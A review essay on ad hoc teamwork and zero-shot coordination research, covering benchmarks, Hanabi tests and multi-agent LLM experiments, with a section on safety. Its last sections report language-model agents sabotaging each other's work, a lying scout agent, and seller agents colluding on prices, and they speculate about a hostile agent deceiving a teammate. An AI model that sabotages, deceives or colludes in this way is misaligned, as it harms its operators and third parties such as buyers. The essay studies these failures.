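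Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by giving all designers the same arbitrary formula for ranking policies. Each designer trains several agents and keeps the one that ranks highest. They proved that this method is optimal when designers may share an algorithm but not labels. They then argued that this result shows the definition is wrong, because zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary agreements. They proposed that designers should share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, but admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

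The stricter definition seems to describe the designer's task better. If prior coordination includes anything arranged beforehand to help agents work together, then a shared training method counts as prior coordination, and zero-shot coordination in this sense falls outside ad hoc teamwork. The survey's classification works better for the tests, where the agent's situation is much the same in both fields.

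Most cross-play tests allow more prior agreement than Treutlein and colleagues wanted, because researchers run the same code with different random seeds. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents this way. In one of its games, two players must pick the same one of five cards after seven turns of pointing at cards. Other-Play gives the players no reason to prefer any card, so each agent is also shown which parts of the scene its partner's neural network is attending to. These agents had the highest cross-play scores in this game and in two larger ones. But the method needs a partner that shares its attention in the same format, which an arbitrary stranger would not do.

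### Training with varied partners

Researchers in both fields now train agents in much the same way. They produce a varied population of partners and then train one agent to do well with all of them. This resembles PLASTIC's use of past teammates, except that a program generates the teammates.

Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, runs self-play many times with different seeds and also saves copies of the agents partway through training, so the population includes weak partners as well as strong ones. Some later methods are designed to make the partners differ in their conventions. CoMeDi, for example, trains policies to score well in self-play but badly with the rest of the population.

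Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out a weakness of this approach. If every training partner sticks to one convention, the agent learns always to follow. In a repeated lever game, it would join a partner on the 0.9 lever and stay there, even if the partner would have switched to a better one. So they add training partners that can follow several conventions but not all of them. The agent has to find out what its partner can do, then either lead it to a better convention or follow its current one. The agent did better than earlier methods when its partners could follow more than one convention. This is close to the problem of the new Mars rover, except that the agent has to discover whether its partner can be led.

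### A controlled comparison

Comparisons between these methods used to be hard to trust, because researchers used different test partners and different amounts of computing. *JaxAHT* (2026) presents a software library and a much more careful benchmark, released in September 2026. It covers three settings:

- Level-Based Foraging, in which agents on a grid collect food, often by working together
- two kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup
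- Mini Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks

For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of training settings. They chose the best combination using one set of partners and ran the final test with another. Neither set had appeared in training. Methods that generate partners each had 195 million steps of training, and methods that only train the ad hoc agent each had 30 million, with both amounts doubled in one of the kitchen tasks. The test partners included hand-written programs, trained agents and, outside Hanabi, imitations of human players. For each partner, the researchers divided the team's score by an estimate of what the best response to that partner would score, so that the agent would not be penalized for having a weak partner.

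No method came first in every task, but Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and a newer method called ROTATE did best overall, and each came first in at least one. Fictitious Co-Play's strong result is surprising, because several of its successors were developed to address its supposed limitations. Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi may have had a slight advantage, because some of the test partners came from CoMeDi and from ordinary self-play, which is also the basis of Fictitious Co-Play.

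The benchmark also compared plain reinforcement learning with LIAM and MeLIBA, which build an explicit summary of the teammate. MeLIBA was clearly better in Overcooked, where one cook may need to fetch onions while the other delivers soup, so the best response depends heavily on the partner. In Level-Based Foraging, the three methods scored about the same. In Mini Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than plain reinforcement learning, perhaps because learning to describe the teammate interfered with learning to score.

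The estimates of best-response scores were unreliable. The researchers had trained an agent with each test partner alone, tried all of these agents with all the partners, and used the highest score for each partner as the estimate. Some ad hoc agents beat that score with partners they had never encountered, apparently because practice with varied partners had taught them things that are hard to learn from one difficult partner. The researchers raised their estimates accordingly. The result also matters for methods such as PLASTIC-Policy, which depend on how well the agent has learned to respond to each past team.

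### Learning about a partner without being told to

Plain reinforcement learning may do well without a built-in teammate model because the agent forms one anyway. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained an agent with a simple memory to play Overcooked with partners who were either quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, or the reverse. The agent was rewarded only for soup, but it could decide which job its partner did.

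The agent learned to give new partners the job they were faster at. A simple statistical model could also estimate the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and its estimates became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers swapped the partner for its opposite halfway through a game, soup production fell and then recovered. An agent that trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs stored much less about them, even less than an agent that had trained with only one partner.

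So an agent seems to learn about its partners when that knowledge is useful. But this was unusually easy in the experiment, because the partners differed in speed, not in their conventions. They also did whatever job the agent gave them, which few unfamiliar partners would do.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less adaptation in a harder test called ICRL4AHT. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on records of other agents learning to play with 80 different partners in a newer version of Overcooked. They hoped the transformers would learn to improve with a new partner over successive games without further training. All the training partners were trained with reinforcement learning, while the main test partners were hand-written programs.

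The transformers' scores stayed flat from the first game to the last. In familiar kitchens, the three methods averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 points, compared with 7.4 for an agent that moved at random. In unfamiliar kitchens, they averaged 2.6, 3.4 and 6.9, compared with 8.0 for the random agent. Most of the points came from partners that could make soup almost unaided, and in one unfamiliar kitchen two of the trained agents did far worse with such partners than the random agent, presumably by getting in the way. Larger networks, longer memories and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem. The result shows that a large and varied set of training partners may be of little use when the new partners are of a different kind. It applies to one game and to agents that learned from recordings, so it does not show that transformers cannot do ad hoc teamwork.

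### Hanabi with human-like partners

Dizdarević and colleagues built a test for comparing the two approaches directly. They trained Hanabi agents on more than 100,000 two-player games from a website for enthusiasts, first to imitate people and then to play more reliably while staying close to human play. Researchers can have their own agent play 1,000 games with these agents but cannot download them. For training, they can use a small set of human games, including 1,858 two-player games.

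| Two-player method | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to imitated humans, full data | all | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to imitated humans, limited data | released games only | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |

The top row is a reference score, since entrants do not have the full data. The best entrant was Off-Belief Learning, a method for zero-shot coordination from 2021. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed, simple policy, so that hints cannot acquire secret meanings. Other-Play had a respectable median but a poor mean, because a game with three mistakes scores zero here and some of its games collapsed. (Hu and colleagues let their players keep the points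 in such games, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.)

Dizdarević and colleagues also entered DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, for 100 games. It averaged 9.91 with two players when given a description of the website's conventions, and 14.62 with three. It beat every other entrant in the three-player contest, but Off-Belief Learning did not take part. Language models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to how well current ones would play.

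Comparing the first three rows is more informative. An agent fitted to its partners did best when it had plenty of data about them, but with only a small sample it did worse than an agent that avoided arbitrary conventions and had no data about people. The full-data agent had an unusually good source, since it learned from the same games as its test partners. All the games also came from one website whose players follow a common family of conventions, so people who learned Hanabi elsewhere might be harder partners for it.

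## What does this research offer for the safety of AI agents?

Most AI safety research studies one system at a time and asks whether it does what people want. But agents that behave well individually and share a goal can still fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination and distinguishes it from conflict, in which the agents' goals partly differ, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people do not want them to.

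In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can prepare an agent without knowing its opponent, because some strategies guarantee a minimum result whatever the other side does. Cooperative tasks offer no comparable guarantee of doing well, because a strategy that works perfectly with one partner may fail with another.

To illustrate this, they trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the result shows that two law-abiding drivers can block an ambulance, but not how often this would happen in practice.

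Hammond and colleagues draw only lightly on this research. Their section on miscoordination cites the 2010 challenge four times, once in connection with agents that did not train together, but never uses the term "ad hoc teamwork". They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. *Worse Together* (2026) expresses more concern, calling miscoordination a safety risk and arguing that giving each user a separate agent can itself create dangerous coordination problems.

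The sources link miscoordination to safety, but the idea that research on ad hoc teamwork could reduce the risk is an inference. The field's most useful contribution at present is probably its testing method, which pairs an agent with partners that its developer did not choose. The field's algorithms are further from practical use, since even the best methods in the JaxAHT benchmark needed millions of training steps in small games.

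### Swarms of identical agents

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, describes what happened when many copies of one model worked on the same project. It does not mention ad hoc teamwork either. In one experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each swarm used one of five Claude models. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, where they proposed changes that had to be merged into the main version.

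The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, left most of their changes unmerged. Swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, but the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they largely avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

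All the games were bad, so these measures describe how the agents worked and not how well they did the job. Working in separate files can also be a sensible way to divide a project.

In an early version of the experiment, all the agents started at once, and 18 out of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they have the same instructions and information. This helps when agents need to match, as in the lever game, but dividing work requires them to choose differently. If two copies follow the rule "do the most important job first", neither does the second job. Choosing at random is not much better, because ten agents picking among ten jobs would cover all of them only about once in 2,800 attempts. The agents need something that differs between them, such as an ID number or a record of who claimed a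 job first.

Anthropic found another failure in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups using Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17% to 36%, even though the agents could discuss the decision first.

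In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Ad hoc teamwork assumes a common objective, which these agents lacked, and Hammond and colleagues would class their situation as conflict. With every model tested, agents sabotaged one another's work. Even so, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Better teamwork could have prevented the sabotage, but all three agents still could not have carried out their instructions.

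### Teams that beat independent agents

Identical agents can also work together very well. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of communicating agents with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. Each team was made up of copies of one model working on the same task, with no set roles or leader.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, teams of five agents solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching a team would take about 33 independent agents. All of the teams' successes came from four of the 25 games. They solved one of these 65% of the time, while no lone agent solved it in 64 attempts. In another task, a team of four shrank a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent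 agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

The advantage depended on two conditions:

- **Enough computing.** Independent agents did better on small budgets. In two of the puzzle games, five agents that had to share one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the same allowance.
- **A reliable measure of progress.** On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the available feedback may not show which partial solution is better, teams of two did no better than two independent attempts.

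Park and colleagues had also given the agents a protocol. Each agent claimed a numbered slot that no other agent could take, then had to declare an approach different from those already claimed. Agents were supposed to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. The slots give identical copies a way to differ, but they are also a form of prior coordination, which an ad hoc agent has to do without.

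*Agensh* (2026) reports that as many as 1,024 agents organised their own roles and working methods when their prompts differed only in ID number. But a single large team is not always the best way to use many agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks and a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one.

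These results contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. In a search for the best solution, one agent's success counts for the whole team, and duplicated work wastes only computing. But in a large software project, one agent's changes can break another's.

### Would shared protocols remove the problem?

If a simple protocol helps this much, developers could agree on one for all their agents. Barrett and colleagues thought such standards might appear, but expected that robots would still need to reason about their teammates. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Collaboration Gap* that standards will not be enough, because nobody can write a protocol that covers every situation in advance or force agents controlled by other parties to follow it.

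Agents can also fail to follow rules they have been given. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of language models on puzzles in which the members had different information and ways to communicate. Agents tried to send messages that their teammates could not receive, even when the instructions described those limits.

A looser kind of agreement is a set of written principles that every developer gives its agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. If they have never agreed what the light means, a guess based on it scores 0 on average, while removing the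 wall guarantees 5.

Several leading models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" would usually mean cat, while GPT-5.2 thought the natural meaning was dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it.

The researchers then told the agents to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention, and the agents now consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention, and it helped much less when agents wrote their whole strategy as code beforehand.

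When one organisation runs all the agents, a protocol is usually better, because there is no reason to make them work without prior coordination. Ad hoc teamwork matters when agents belong to different organisations, or when something happens that the protocol does not cover.

### Can language models simply talk to each other?

The robots in early ad hoc teamwork research could say little or nothing to one another. Language models can ask an unfamiliar teammate what it plans to do, and this helps. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in a survival game where some tasks require agents to act together or in quick succession. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents scored 17.5% of the maximum for coordination when they could send messages and 5.3% when they could not.

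Even with messages, models had trouble coordinating with unfamiliar partners. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams that mixed different models, and all six coordinated worse than the same models did on average in teams of their own copies, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six did better on the game's other tasks, so the mixed teams were not simply weaker overall. The researchers acknowledge that six teams in one game are only initial evidence.

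Davidson and colleagues connect language models with ad hoc teamwork, citing the 2010 paper. They gave each of two agents half of a maze map and let them talk freely, but required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map.

Communication failed in one conversation because one agent gave positions as row and then column, while the other read them as column and then row. The mismatch was not obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same either way. Conversation itself depends on shared conventions, and the agents had not checked this one. A clear opening message helped. When the stronger model o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second.

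Some results for language models are more encouraging. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to match each other's answers without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but did poorly when the obvious choice depended on culture or common sense about numbers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that Hanabi teams combining a stronger and a weaker model scored between what each scored when playing with copies of itself, whereas the self-play agents described earlier did far worse with strangers. Language models probably have an advantage because they learn from much of the same human writing, although neither study establishes that this is the reason.

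It is less clear whether better models will solve the rest, as Hammond and colleagues expect them to. Anthropic's newer models merged more of their work, but Hayler and colleagues found no reliable improvement in the cat and dog game. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Teammates with other goals

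An agent designed to help its teammates may be unsafe if it assumes that they all want the same thing. Mirsky and colleagues' definition of ad hoc teamwork allows teammates to have some goals of their own, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) points out that nearly all research still gives everyone the same reward.

One game tested what happens when two agents' goals differ. The agents move around a grid and can earn 1 point each by meeting at a corner they both want, or either can go to the centre alone for 0.2 points. If they want different corners, the centre is the sensible choice, but an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose it less than 30% of the time. It kept going to corners where its teammate had no reason to join it.

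A method called GRILL separates choosing a goal from learning how to reach it. The agent first learns to reach various goals by imitating recordings of other agents. It then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue with a given teammate. GRILL did better than LIAM and the other methods tested, most clearly in a fruit-collecting game, where over 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. It still missed some opportunities to cooperate.

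This addresses different goals but not deception. The agent had only one teammate, could see the whole grid, and received a slightly noisy but never deliberately false signal of what the teammate wanted. Anthropic tested deception with an agent that chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

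PLASTIC would probably be easy to deceive, because it relies on new teammates behaving like familiar ones. A hostile agent could imitate a helpful type until it had a good chance to do harm. This is an inference, because Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC only with teammates that shared its goal. Skill at coordinating without communication could also help agents collude. In another Anthropic experiment, competing sellers matched prices to the penny using only a public listings board.
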